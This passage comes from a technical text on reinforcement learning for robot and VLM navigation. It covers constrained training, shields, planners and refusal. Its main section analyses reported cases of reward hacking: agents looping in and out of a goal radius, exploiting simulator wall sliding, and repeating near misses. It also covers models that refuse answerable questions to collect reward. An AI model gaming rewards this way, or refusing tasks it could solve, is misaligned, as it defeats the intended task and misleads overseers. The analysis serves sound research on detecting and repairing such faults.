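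The full reward doesn't quite fall to zero when the car leaves the road. An answer without reasoning earns 0.9 S plus 0.1 for correct format. An answer with reasoning earns 0.8 S, plus 0.1 for format and 0.1 if the reasoning agrees with the trajectory. An off-road trajectory, for which S is zero, can still earn 0.1 or 0.2. These small terms hardly matter when the group also contains a good trajectory. But if all 16 answers leave the road, their rewards differ only in these terms, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the differences. The update would then favour answers whose reasoning matches their off-road trajectory.

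Reinforcement learning reduced the share of test scenes in which the car left the drivable area from 5.6 to 2.7 percent, while the progress score rose from 80.3 to 90.2. The time-to-collision score, which is part of the sum and can therefore be offset by gains in progress, fell from 94.2 to 92.3. Some of that drop may be noise, since the score varied by about 1.1 points between evaluation runs.

Taking the best of six trajectories per scene lowered the off-road share only to 2.3 percent. If "best" means the highest driving score, then in most scenes where the model still leaves the road, all six trajectories do. Similar scenes in training would produce groups with no on-road trajectory to reinforce.

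### Limiting the average number of violations

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the reward and the violations apart. Each step has a reward r and a cost c, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return whose expected total cost stays within a limit d:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

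The usual way to solve this is the Lagrangian method, which turns the cost back into a penalty and adjusts its size during training. The agent maximizes r − λc, and after each batch of episodes the algorithm updates λ:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{C} - d)\right)$$

Here C̄ is the average cost per episode in the batch, and η sets the size of the adjustment. λ rises when the agent violates the constraint more than d allows and falls when it violates it less.

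In this example on the small map, each blocked cell has a cost of 1, d = 0.3, η = 0.01, there is no discounting and λ starts at 0. For simplicity, the example assumes that the agent always switches at once to the route with the highest return. The agent first takes the line through the building, which crosses three blocked cells, so λ rises by 0.027 per update. After three updates λ is 0.081, above the threshold of 0.067, and the agent changes to route A. λ then falls by 0.003 per update until it drops below the threshold, and the agent goes through the building again. From then on, it repeats a cycle of one update through the building and nine on route A, which averages 0.3 blocked cells per episode, exactly the limit.

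Real policies change more gradually, but the example shows why λ can oscillate and why a limit on the average cost permits occasional violations. In theory, setting d to 0 would rule out violations, since costs can't be negative. But a policy that gives every action some probability never reaches an average cost of exactly zero, so λ would keep rising and the agent would become more and more cautious.

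The method removes the need to tune the penalty by hand for each map. If row 1 is always closed, λ rises past 0.2 automatically. A mixture of maps is harder. Suppose row 1 is closed in one episode out of ten. With λ = 0.1, the agent takes route A when row 1 is open and goes through the building when it is closed. The average is again 0.3, which meets the constraint, so λ stays at 0.1 even though the policy fails on every closed map.

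### Constrained training in simulated rooms

SafeVLA (2025) applies constrained training to vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take images and instructions and output robot movements. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), SafeVLA sets a separate limit for each type of safety cost and includes steps to elicit unsafe behaviour so that the model can learn from violations.

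*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) compares its own method with SafeVLA and with a model trained only on the task reward. In Safety-CHORES Nav, a robot must reach a target in a simulated home while avoiding hazards such as fragile objects, dangerous equipment and blind spots. In TurtleBot-Nav, a small wheeled robot crosses a cluttered room. The paper's success rate counts an episode only if the robot reaches the goal without any violation, so the table calls it safe success, in percent. Cost is the average total per episode.

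| Training | Safety-CHORES safe success | Safety-CHORES cost | TurtleBot safe success | TurtleBot cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 45 | 13.2 | 30 | 22.2 |
| SafeVLA | 59 | 1.82 | 34 | 14.6 |
| ShieldVLA | 68 | 1.44 | 54 | 6.9 |

SafeVLA cut the cost by 86 percent in the first environment but by only 34 percent in the second. The average cost on Safety-CHORES is low partly because at least 59 percent of episodes had no violations, which means that the episodes with violations had an average cost of at least 4.4.

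These SafeVLA figures come from the team behind a competing method. The team reports one SafeVLA result per environment but trained its own method three times. The cost of that method on Safety-CHORES varied by 0.23 between runs, so the 0.38 gap there is modest. The gap on TurtleBot-Nav is much larger than the variation between runs.

In ShieldVLA, Tayal and Nambi train a critic to estimate the worst safety margin the agent will face if it acts as safely as it can. This estimate indicates whether the agent can still stay safe from its current position. A car on open road may already be too close to a wall to stop in time, but a cost that counts only collisions doesn't reflect the danger until the car hits the wall. The policy learns from the task reward alone where the critic predicts that the agent can stay safe, and learns only to increase the predicted margin everywhere else.

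The researchers also tried the same critic as an ordinary Lagrangian penalty on TurtleBot-Nav, which gave a cost of 7.8 and a safe success rate of 33 percent. Most of the reduction in cost relative to SafeVLA therefore came from the critic and penalty, while nearly all of the improvement in success came from separating the two kinds of training.

The critic normally learns from graded safety scores that a VLM gives to the camera images. When the researchers replaced these scores with a plain collision signal, the TurtleBot cost fell further, to 2.8, but safe success dropped to 31 percent. A robot can have a low violation count simply because it makes little progress.

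Despite the name, nothing shields the robot once training ends. In 46 percent of TurtleBot episodes, the trained policy failed to reach the goal or committed at least one violation. *VLSA* (2025) criticises safety training in general on the same grounds, arguing that behaviour still depends on the model's probabilities and that no explicit mechanism enforces a boundary while the robot acts.

### Removing forbidden actions

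An action mask is such a mechanism. Before the agent chooses, a program sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Suppose the policy at the start of the small map gives a probability of 0.7 to moving right, 0.2 to moving down and 0.1 to stopping. Moving right leads into the building, so the mask removes it, and rescaling gives 0.67 to moving down and 0.33 to stopping. The agent can't enter the building, but it is now much more likely to stop where it is.

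If the agent trains with the mask, the algorithm also has to use the rescaled probabilities in its updates. Otherwise, the ratio ρ in GRPO would compare probabilities that the agent never used to choose its actions.

A VLM that writes moves can use the same technique. A program tracks which cell the moves have reached and blocks the word for any move into a wall. Coordinates are harder to mask, because the program must also check whether the line from the previous point crosses a wall, and a coordinate may take several tokens to write.

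Checking only the next cell is enough on the small map, where the agent can always stop, but not for the car that can no longer brake. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) addresses this with a shield, a program computed in advance from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The shield allows only actions that leave the agent able to follow the rule from then on, under every outcome possible in the model. It can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace the agent's choice only when that choice is unsafe.

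Replacing actions complicates learning because the designer has to decide whether to credit the action the agent attempted or the one the shield substituted. For example, the agent might try to walk into the building, and the shield might substitute a move down, after which the agent reaches the goal. If the attempted move gets the credit, the agent learns to walk into buildings and will depend on the shield from then on.

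The guarantee holds only if the shield's model is accurate. The shield needs a correct map and the agent's correct position. If the agent is at (0,0) but the shield places it at (0,1), the shield will allow a move to the right, into the building. The model also has to cover every possible result of a command, including a turn that falls short or a wheel that slips. A VLN agent in an unfamiliar building usually starts without a map, so its shield would have to rely on its sensors.

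Martin, Paquet and colleagues (2026), in *CoPlanVLM*, use a filter of the replacing kind on two small wheeled robots, without any reinforcement learning. Let D be the distance from a point just ahead of the robot to the nearest obstacle, and R the safety radius. The filter computes

$$h = D^2 - R^2$$

and requires that h never fall faster than αh, for a fixed positive α. Far from an obstacle, the robot may approach quickly. As h nears zero, the permitted speed of approach does too. The same condition applies to the other robot. From the commands that satisfy both, the filter picks the one closest to what the controller wanted.

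### Letting a planner draw the route

The strictest approach is to have a conventional search program, not the model, draw the route. A program such as A* finds the lowest-cost path over a grid and never enters a cell marked as blocked, so its routes are always map-valid on the mask it receives.

*PathPainter* (2026) prompts an image generator, Google's Gemini, to colour the passable ground on an aerial photograph and mark the destination. The coloured area serves as a mask, and A* finds a route constrained to it. The search also penalizes points near the mask's edge, which favours the middle of the road without requiring it. The system does not use reinforcement learning.

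The researchers compared this with asking Gemini to draw the path directly, using 1,000 pairs of start and goal points per image. Success means that A* found a connected path on what the model had drawn. Validity is the share of that path on annotated roads, measured only for successful cases.

| Method | Familiar dataset: success | Validity | Unfamiliar dataset: success | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
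| Gemini draws the passable ground | 90.2 | 93.2 | 76.6 | 90.4 |
| Gemini draws the path | 28.0 | 91.0 | 29.3 | 82.8 |
| SAMRoad, a road-mapping model | 85.3 | 99.4 | 33.9 | 97.5 |

"Familiar" means familiar to the road-mapping model, since neither use of Gemini involved training on these data. Drawing the whole passable area worked far better than drawing a path. SAMRoad's paths stayed on annotated roads more reliably, but on the unfamiliar dataset its maps had so many gaps that most searches found no path. Gemini's validity is lower partly because the annotations leave out some real roads.

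In a park, a four-legged robot using the system completed a 285-metre route in nine of ten trials. The tenth failed because the robot misjudged its own position, an error that a valid route can't prevent.

However, a planner that knows only the goal will ignore the directions. If the directions describe route B, A* still returns route A because it is shorter. Martin and colleagues solve this by using GPT-4o to choose intermediate points, which A* joins in order. With the points (0,3), (4,3) and (4,0), A* returns route B on the small map.

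Their program also repairs bad choices by moving a blocked point to the nearest free cell within a metre, or dropping it if there is none. Suppose the cells of the small map are a metre wide and the model chooses (2,2), in the middle of the hedge. The free cells (2,1) and (2,3) are equally near. If the program picks (2,1), the route from there to the goal completes route A, which is valid on the map but on the wrong side of the hedge.

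Combining such repairs with reinforcement learning could hide the agent's mistakes during training. If the planner turns both a sensible answer and a line through a building into the same route, and only that route is scored, both answers get the same reward. The reward then gives GRPO no signal to make the line less likely.

### Refusing when no route exists

Sometimes no route is acceptable. If row 3 of the small map closes as well as the passage in row 1, the agent should refuse. The line through the building would earn 0.3 under the penalty of 0.1 and 0 under the multiplied reward, while a refusal would earn 0 under both.

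Chen and colleagues train a system called LaTraNav to refuse an instruction when no route satisfies it. The instruction describes the robot, the destination and any restrictions on the route. Given this and a camera image, a vision-language model (VLM) decides whether a route exists and, if so, marks the goal and the passable region. A second network then draws a path in the image. Both learn from labelled examples, without reinforcement learning.

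LaTraNav accepted none of the 1,812 test tasks that had no feasible route, while an untrained VLM accepted 66 percent of them. LaTraNav wrongly refused 4.2 percent of the 11,768 feasible tasks. These are strong results, though the test tasks came from the same sources as the training data. A version whose two networks were trained separately also accepted no infeasible tasks, so the ability to refuse comes from the labelled examples and doesn't depend on training the networks together.

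LaTraNav's second network receives the VLM's internal representation of the passable region but doesn't have to stay inside the region the VLM marks, so passability is closer to a preference than a constraint. The researchers compared this network with A*, which searched the marked region itself, using the same predicted goals. In the next table, a path violates the constraint if its share of points outside the true region is more than 5 percentage points above the reference path's share. To succeed, a path must end near the true goal without violating the constraint.

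| Path drawn by | Success, feasible tasks | No path, feasible tasks | Violations, among paths drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* on the predicted region | 51.6% | 30.5% | 11.9% |
| LaTraNav's second network | 64.0% | 4.2% | 20.9% |

A* violated the constraint about half as often. It never leaves the predicted region, so its violations come from errors in the prediction. But it returned no path for almost a third of the feasible tasks, because the start or goal lay outside the region or the region was split into disconnected parts. The violation rates also cover different sets of tasks, since A* returned fewer paths.

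The comparison puts A* at some disadvantage because it couldn't move a start or goal to the nearest passable point, as Martin and colleagues' program does with blocked points. Allowing this might recover some of the missing paths while still requiring passable ground between the two ends.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning would need a reward for refusing. Rewarding every refusal would teach it to refuse hard tasks that it could solve, so it should get the reward only when a planner finds no route on the true mask. On the small map with both ways closed, a correct refusal would then get a higher reward than the line through the building, as long as the penalty or the multiplication keeps the line's reward low enough.

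## Reward hacking reported in navigation

An agent that collects a reward for refusing tasks it could have solved is reward hacking, because it gains measured reward in a way that doesn't serve the task. Researchers have reported several cases of reward hacking in navigation, but they don't all use the term for the same thing. In one case the simulator caused the problem, and in another the more likely cause was the mix of training examples.

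### What counts as reward hacking

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on a proxy reward and scored them on a second reward that expressed what the designer wanted. In one traffic simulation, the designer wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. The agent controlled cars that had to merge onto a highway. Agents with small models merged the cars, but agents with larger models stopped them on the ramp. This kept the average speed high because most cars were already on the highway and could keep moving fast, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

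Write R(π) for the average training reward of a policy π, and U(π) for how well it does the actual task. The policy hacks the reward, compared with another policy π₀, if

$$R(\pi) > R(\pi_0) \quad \text{and} \quad U(\pi) < U(\pi_0)$$

The comparison policy can be an earlier stage of the same training run, or the same model trained on a different reward. Both inequalities concern what an agent does, so a loophole in a reward formula isn't reward hacking by itself. Under SeeNav-Agent's step reward, an agent would gain reward by stepping away from its target and back, but that doesn't show that any agent did it.

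The inequalities also don't identify the cause of the unwanted behaviour. Checking whether the behaviour itself earns reward, and what it takes to stop it, helps to find the cause.

| Explanation | Does the unwanted behaviour earn reward? | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Yes, because of the reward formula | Change the reward |
| Simulator fault | Yes, because the simulator allows something that a real robot can't do | Change the simulator |
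| Imbalanced data | No, but it costs little, because the situations where it is wrong are rare | Change the mix of examples |
| Incapacity | No | Improve the model or its training |

Researchers can rule out inability by showing that the same model does the task under a different reward, or that it did so earlier in training.

### Walking in and out of the goal radius

Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) report the clearest case in *OVRL-v2*. Their agent sees a photo taken at the goal and has to find that place in an unfamiliar building. It can step forward 0.25 metres, turn 30 degrees or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 1 metre of the goal.

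They first used a reward that Al-Halah, Ramakrishnan and Grauman had proposed in 2022, which also encourages the agent to end up looking the right way. Let d be the geodesic distance to the goal and θ the angle, in radians, by which the agent's view is off. With the constants from the paper, the reward is

$$r_t = 5\,[\text{stop},\ d_t < 1] + 5\,[\text{stop},\ \theta_t < 25^\circ] + [d_t < 1]\,(\theta_{t-1} - \theta_t) + (d_{t-1} - d_t) - 0.01$$

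The first two terms reward a good stop, the third rewards turning the right way, the fourth is the usual progress reward and the last is a step cost. (As printed, the second term would pay 5 for stopping anywhere in the building with the right view. The text explains that the angle rewards apply only within the goal radius.)

The fault is in the third term, which rewards the agent for turning the right way and penalizes it equally for turning back, but only inside the radius. The agent can therefore enter, turn for reward, leave, turn back without penalty and enter again.

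Suppose the goal photo looks north and the agent stands 1.1 metres north of the goal, facing south. The next table shows the agent going through one loop, with the original angle term and with the repaired version described below.

| Part of the loop | Steps | Progress reward | Angle reward, original | Angle reward, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step in, facing south | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn to face north | 6 | 0 | +3.14 | +3.14 |
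| Step out, facing north | 1 | −0.25 | 0 | −3.14 |
| Turn to face south | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 0 | +3.14 | 0 |

Step penalties total 0.14 over the 14 steps, so each loop earns a net 3.00 under the original reward. A perfect stop earns 10 and can happen only once, while four loops earn 12 and an episode of 1,000 steps can fit 71 loops. Discounting doesn't remove the incentive. With γ = 0.99, looping endlessly has a discounted value of about 22 from the start of the first loop, more than twice the value of stopping perfectly right away.

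This example measures θ from the direction the goal photo faces. Yadav and colleagues describe θ as the angle to the goal's location, but an agent that only walks forwards on an open floor couldn't exploit a reward based on that angle. It would have to face away from the goal to leave the radius and towards it to return, so its unpenalized turn outside would be the same turn that earns reward inside. Their agent did exploit the reward, so the code probably compared the agent's heading with the photo's.

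The repair sets the angle to π, the largest possible value, everywhere outside the radius, and rewards the change in this adjusted angle at every step. When the agent leaves the radius, it now loses all the reward it gained by turning, as the last column shows. The new term is a difference of potentials, as the shaping theorem requires, so it sums to zero around any loop. Only the step cost remains, so the agent now loses 0.14 each time it completes the loop.

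Yadav and colleagues trained agents for 500 million steps. With the original reward, their strongest model began to exploit the loop after about 300 million steps. Its training reward rose sharply, while its SR and SPL in unseen buildings fell sharply. With the repaired reward, both scores kept improving. The table compares two image-processing networks, a small ResNet-50 and a larger vision transformer pretrained to reconstruct partly hidden images.

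| Network | Reward | SR | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Original | 60.6 | 27.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Repaired | 59.9 | 33.5 |
| Vision transformer | Original | 76.5 | 44.1 |
| Vision transformer | Repaired | 82.0 | 58.7 |

These figures understate the damage, because Yadav and colleagues tested each agent every 25 million steps and reported the checkpoint with the highest SR. The 76.5 is the best result under the original reward, and the agent was much worse by the end of training. The table also can't isolate the effect of looping, since the repaired reward changes what the agent learns before it discovers the loop.

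This case meets every part of the definition of reward hacking. Reward rose while success fell, the same network did well under another reward, and the loop uses only ordinary steps and turns that a real robot could make.

### Sliding along walls

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) reports that agents gained from a fault in the Habitat simulator. The study examined whether scores in Habitat predict scores on a real robot. The agents had to reach a point given by its distance and direction, and stop within 0.2 metres of it.

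Researchers trained nine agents by reinforcement learning, with different sensors and simulator settings. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a real room in three ways, scanned each arrangement in 3D and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator. Each agent attempted the same five routes through each arrangement, three times on a small wheeled robot and three times in the simulated replica. This made 810 runs in total, and the 405 on the real robot took about 40 hours.

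Kadian and colleagues computed what they call the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation between the nine agents' scores in simulation and on the robot. A value of 1 means that the scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. With the settings of a 2019 Habitat competition, the coefficient for success was only 0.18. All but one of the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely.

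One reason was Habitat's handling of collisions. An agent that walked into a wall at an angle slid along it, whereas the real robot's bump sensors made it stop. Habitat also measured such a step as a straight line from its start to the end of the slide. If the agent slid around a corner, that line could pass through the wall, so the agent got credit for a path shorter than any passable one.

The researchers then turned sliding off in the replica and tested the same agents again, without retraining them.

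| Replica setting | Correlation, SPL | Correlation, success | Pairs of agents in the wrong order by SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding on | 0.603 | 0.18 | 9 of 36 |
| Sliding off | 0.875 | 0.844 | 5 of 36 |

Kadian and colleagues chose the new setting from a search that also varied the noise in the agent's movements. Both the best setting and the competition's had no noise, so the whole improvement comes from the change to sliding. The direction of the change is believable, but its size is uncertain because only nine agents were tested. The usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.18, and from about 0.41 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.844.

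It is less clear that training taught the agents to exploit sliding. Kadian and colleagues write that policies that do so "fail disastrously in the real world", but their results for the real robot don't show this. The next table gives the mean SPL of the three agents trained in each way. The Gibson columns come from simulated tests in a large collection of scanned buildings.

| Training | Real robot | Replica, sliding on | Replica, sliding off | Gibson, sliding on | Gibson, sliding off |
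|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding on, no movement noise | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Sliding off, half noise | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Sliding off, full noise | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

On the real robot, agents trained with sliding did as well as the better of the two groups trained without it. Every group scored higher when the test allowed sliding, even those trained without it, so part of the inflation in scores doesn't depend on agents learning to exploit sliding. The best evidence that agents did learn to exploit it comes from the Gibson buildings, where turning sliding off lowered scores by 0.27 for agents trained with it and by 0.17 on average for the others. This comparison is still imperfect, because no agents were trained with both sliding and noise, or with neither.

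Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, attribute reward hacking either to bugs and simplifications in a simulator or to a mismatch between the written and intended reward. Learned wall sliding counts as reward hacking in this broad sense, but calling it a simulator fault is more useful because the reward was sound. The same reward would have given no credit for sliding in a simulator that stopped the agent at walls, and changing the reward's constants would not have made the replica more realistic.

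Truong, Chernova and Batra (2021), in *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents*, later turned sliding off so that agents couldn't exploit it in this way. They also counted any episode with more than 40 collisions as a failure.

### An agent that almost never stopped

*VISOR* (Taioli, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reward hacking" for something different. Its agent searches a simulated home for an object described in words, such as a cabinet with a mirror on top. The agent is a VLM with 3 billion parameters that sees a map of the area explored so far and a wide camera view with letters marking places it could go. It writes out its reasoning, then chooses a letter or stops. A conventional planner moves it to the chosen place.

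After supervised fine-tuning, the researchers applied a variant of GRPO that computes the probability ratio ρ for a whole answer instead of for each token. The reward gave a little credit for correct format and more for choosing the correct action, either the letter closest to the target by geodesic distance or the stop command. The model trained on separate recorded decisions, so the reward did not depend on whether a search succeeded.

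The trained model almost never stopped. It continued to write coherent reasons for its choices, but it didn't end its searches.

The reason lies in the training data, where only 1,698 of 36,170 recorded decisions (4.7 percent) called for stopping. A model that never stops can therefore be right up to 95.3 percent of the time. If it always picks the correct letter when it should keep going, it gains by stopping only when the object is more likely than not to be within a metre. Before the model sees an image, the odds that stopping is correct are about 1 to 20, so the image must be about 20 times as likely near the object as elsewhere to justify stopping. Taioli and colleagues report that the model judges distance poorly, so images would rarely provide such strong evidence.

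To fix this, they trained the model on equal numbers of stopping and non-stopping cases. With even odds, any evidence that the object is near makes stopping the better choice. The model began to stop, but sometimes too early. This side effect was predictable, because half of the decisions in the balanced data are stops, while a real search calls for at most one stop among many moves.

On a benchmark of object categories new to the model, success rate (SR) went from 21.8 to 22.0 percent after reinforcement learning on the balanced data, while success weighted by path length (SPL) rose from 8.6 to 11.9. On a set that used synonyms for familiar categories, SR fell from 24.8 to 19.8. When the researchers stopped the agent automatically within a metre of the target, SR on the new categories rose to 28.5, so deciding when to stop was still a major weakness.

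"Imbalanced data" is a better label for this failure than "reward hacking". Each missed stop scored zero for the action, so failing to stop never earned any reward, and a model that stopped at the right moments would have scored 100 percent instead of 95. The fix changed only the data, not the reward. Some incapacity also contributed, since a model that judged distance well would have had little trouble with the original data. The two inequalities may well hold, if reinforcement learning raised the share of correct letters while fewer searches succeeded, but this can't be checked because Taioli and colleagues publish no scores for the model that didn't stop.

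The reward was also part of the problem. A successful search has many moves but only one stop, so moves will always outnumber stops in the recorded decisions. Because the reward scores each decision separately, the stop counts no more than any single move, even though the search fails without it. If the reward had been for completed searches, a model that never stops would have received no reward.

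### Near misses instead of collisions

Huck and colleagues used reinforcement learning to test a mobile robot. Their agent steered a simulated factory worker, using positions instead of camera images, and its task was to find ways to make the robot hit the worker. The robot's controller predicted the worker's path. In two of the three versions tested, the robot also had a laser scanner that triggered an emergency stop when anything came too close.

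At each time step, the agent received a risk score. With D as the distance between worker and robot, and v_H and v_R as their speeds, each divided by its maximum, the score was

$$\text{risk} = \begin{cases} 100\,(1 + v_H v_R) & \text{in a collision} \\ e^{-D} & \text{if there is no contact and the robot is moving} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The small middle score was meant to guide the agent towards the robot. But because the agent received the sum of the scores over the whole episode, it learned to collect the small one repeatedly. The worker walked in front of the robot, the scanner stopped the robot, the worker stepped away, and the robot started again. This cycle continued until the 30-second limit. In some runs the behaviour stalled the simulation. A rule that ended the episode if the worker lingered near the robot reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

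One step at a distance of 1 metre from the moving robot scores 0.37, so 272 such steps earn as much reward as the mildest collision. A collision also ended the episode, so the agent could earn no more small rewards. Whether the loop earned more than an early collision depends on the length of a time step and the discount, which the paper doesn't give. The agent may have settled into the loop before it learned to cause collisions reliably.

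Either case is reward hacking, because the reward formula rewarded the near misses themselves. Huck and colleagues solved it by giving the agent no reward until the end of the episode, then giving it the highest risk score it had reached. Under this rule, 272 near misses at 1 metre earn 0.37 and one collision earns at least 100. They found no further cases of the loop. The agent also found more collisions than random behaviour in 24 of 27 comparisons, compared with 19 for the agent rewarded with the sum.

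As further support, they cite run times that fell by 19 to 61 percent, depending on the set-up. What weakens this evidence is that collisions end episodes early, so an agent that causes more of them finishes sooner anyway. Run times also fell by 19 to 29 percent in the set-ups without a laser scanner, where the worker couldn't have triggered the scanner's emergency stop.

Using the maximum reward suits this task because one collision is enough to expose a fault. It would work badly for other tasks. For example, a navigation agent rewarded only for the step where it made the most progress would earn as much from that step as from the whole route.

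### Why these cases don't give a rate

Pan and colleagues list earlier cases of reward hacking, including a navigation grid with a faulty sensor and several Atari games in which the agent circles to collect a small reward repeatedly. The bicycle that rode in circles in 1998 is another example. These are individual cases that somebody noticed, and nobody has counted the training runs in which no reward hacking occurred.

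The reported cases are also unlikely to be typical. An agent that takes a slightly odd route for a slightly higher reward may look like an ordinary, mediocre agent, so it is harder to spot than one that greatly increases its reward by moving in a loop. Yadav and colleagues suggest that earlier users of the angle reward missed its flaw because their experiments were too small for an agent to discover it. Papers that report only an agent's best stage, as most of the *OVRL-v2* tables do, can also leave out a later collapse.

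Pan and colleagues examined nine rewards, and five lowered performance on the true objective. They designed all nine to be faulty, so this isn't a failure rate for ordinary practice. They also found that more capable agents often exploit such faults more, which suggests that a reward that worked for a small model needs to be checked again when a larger one trains on it.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of how to measure the rate of reward hacking, although their task is deciding whether to answer or refuse questions about images rather than navigation. They trained models of several sizes on fixed data and used a separate, much larger model to judge the answers. When the reward strongly favoured refusing, the judge classed 42.6 percent of the smallest model's answers as reward hacking, compared with 18.3 percent for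 the largest trained model.

Yao and colleagues also computed the share of hacking among only those answers that earned more reward than the model's answer to the same question before reinforcement learning. In several settings this share was higher than the overall share, which they take as proof that training creates new failures. It is good evidence that the extra reward went disproportionately to bad answers. But the earlier answer could also have been a hack that earned less reward, so they would need the judge to classify both answers to show that a failure is new.

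Such a study would be easier for navigation in a simulator, because the simulator can measure success directly, without a second model to judge it. Researchers would need to choose the rewards and models in advance, record training reward and SR throughout every run, and count the runs in which reward rose while SR fell. This count would not reveal a fault like wall sliding, which raises both reward and SR in simulation, so finding it would still require tests on a real robot.

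## Failures when conditions change

An agent trained with a sound reward and an accurate simulator can still fail after training, because it may meet situations that training did not include. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use a distribution shift. Four kinds matter most in navigation: the agent's own mistakes can lead it to unfamiliar places, it can enter a new building, its camera images or movements can change, and the goal can be away from where it always was in training.

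All four lower the success rate (SR), so the success rate alone doesn't identify the cause. A test that changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed can identify it.

| Change | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|
| The agent's own mistakes | It succeeds from points on the expert's route but fails from nearby points off it, in the same building |
| A new building | It succeeds in familiar buildings but fails on equally hard routes in unfamiliar ones |
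| Altered images or motion | It succeeds on a set of routes, then fails on the same routes with one disturbance switched on |
| A moved goal | It still moves well, but goes to where the goal used to be |

### How small errors add up

Imitation learning shows an agent only the states that the expert visited. Suppose the agent picks a wrong action 2 percent of the time in those states and can never recover from one. It then completes a route of T steps with probability

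$$(1 - 0.02)^T$$

If an agent has an independent 2 percent chance of error at each step, and any error makes it fail the route, it would complete the 6 moves of route A on the small map 89 percent of the time. It would complete the 43 decisions of the embodied version of route A 42 percent of the time, and a route of 50 steps 36 percent of the time. To complete the 50 steps 90 percent of the time, it would need an error rate of about 0.2 percent per step.

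The number of mistakes can also grow faster than the length of the route. If every action after the first mistake is also wrong, the 50-step route has 19 wrong actions on average, compared with one if errors are independent. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that, in general, a policy with error rate ε in the expert's states can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. With an error rate of 0.1 percent and under the same assumption, doubling the route from 50 to 100 steps raises the average number of wrong actions from 1.3 to 4.9, nearly four times as many.

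Real agents do better than this, because many wrong actions do little harm. In Kåsene and Lison's results, most successful walks included at least one action that differed from the expert's. How much the errors compound therefore depends on how well the agent recovers, a skill it can't learn from the expert's own routes.

### Learning from the agent's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to supply the missing examples. The agent first trains on a recording of the expert acting. Then the agent acts, and the expert labels each state along its path with the action the expert would take there. The agent trains again on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds the expert can take some of the actions, so that a poor agent doesn't fill the data with states that a better one would never visit.

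Suppose an agent on the small map should follow route B but steps right from (0,1) to (1,1). The imitation training data has no example for that cell. DAgger adds one, with "left" as the correct action.

The extra cost of DAgger's policy grows in proportion to uTε instead of T²ε, given enough rounds and an agent that can learn to match the expert well in the states it reaches. ε is the agent's error rate in those states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The wrong step to (1,1) adds only two moves, so u is small. But no expert can undo a premature stop command, so u can then be as large as the cost of the whole remaining episode, which makes the guarantee much weaker for stopping than for steering.

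Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a track that floats in space. A simple controller steered from a shrunken image of the screen. With plain imitation, more laps from the human expert didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all much alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of about 1,000 examples each, and never fell after 15. In a second game, plain imitation often left the character stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and the data therefore contained no example of getting free.

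Reinforcement learning reaches such states without an expert because the agent trains on walks it chose itself. If one walk in a GRPO group leaves the route, returns and reaches the goal, the moves that brought it back can earn a positive advantage. But the agent must recover by chance at least once before it can learn from the recovery, which is one reason to begin with imitation. In Li and colleagues' experiments on R2R, reinforcement learning without the imitation stage gave an SR of 64.3, compared with 79.4 for imitation alone.

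### Forcing an agent to make mistakes

Li and colleagues directly tested how well agents recover from bad actions. In unseen R2R buildings, they made each agent take its least probable action for the first one, two or three steps, then its most probable action at every later step. They compared NavGRPO with ScaleVLN, the imitation-trained agent from which it started.

| Forced bad steps | ScaleVLN SR | NavGRPO SR | ScaleVLN SPL | NavGRPO SPL |
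|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4 | 81.9 | 70.0 | 72.7 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 59.1 | 67.0 |
| 2 | 75.7 | 76.5 | 54.3 | 65.1 |
| 3 | 74.2 | 75.4 | 47.8 | 62.7 |

Li and colleagues emphasize that NavGRPO's SPL was 14.9 points higher than ScaleVLN's after three forced bad steps. Its SR was only 1.2 points higher, compared with 2.5 points without forced steps, because NavGRPO's SR fell by 6.5 points and ScaleVLN's by 5.2. Both agents usually recovered, but NavGRPO took much shorter routes when it did. Dividing SPL by SR gives the average path efficiency of successful walks, which was 0.83 for NavGRPO and 0.64 for ScaleVLN after three bad steps, while both had 0.88 or 0.89 without them.

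These results suggest that imitation-trained agents can recover from mistakes. ScaleVLN still succeeded 74 percent of the time after three wrong steps, whereas an agent that couldn't recover would almost never have succeeded. Reinforcement learning made the recovery more efficient, probably because NavGRPO's reward deducts points for extra length.

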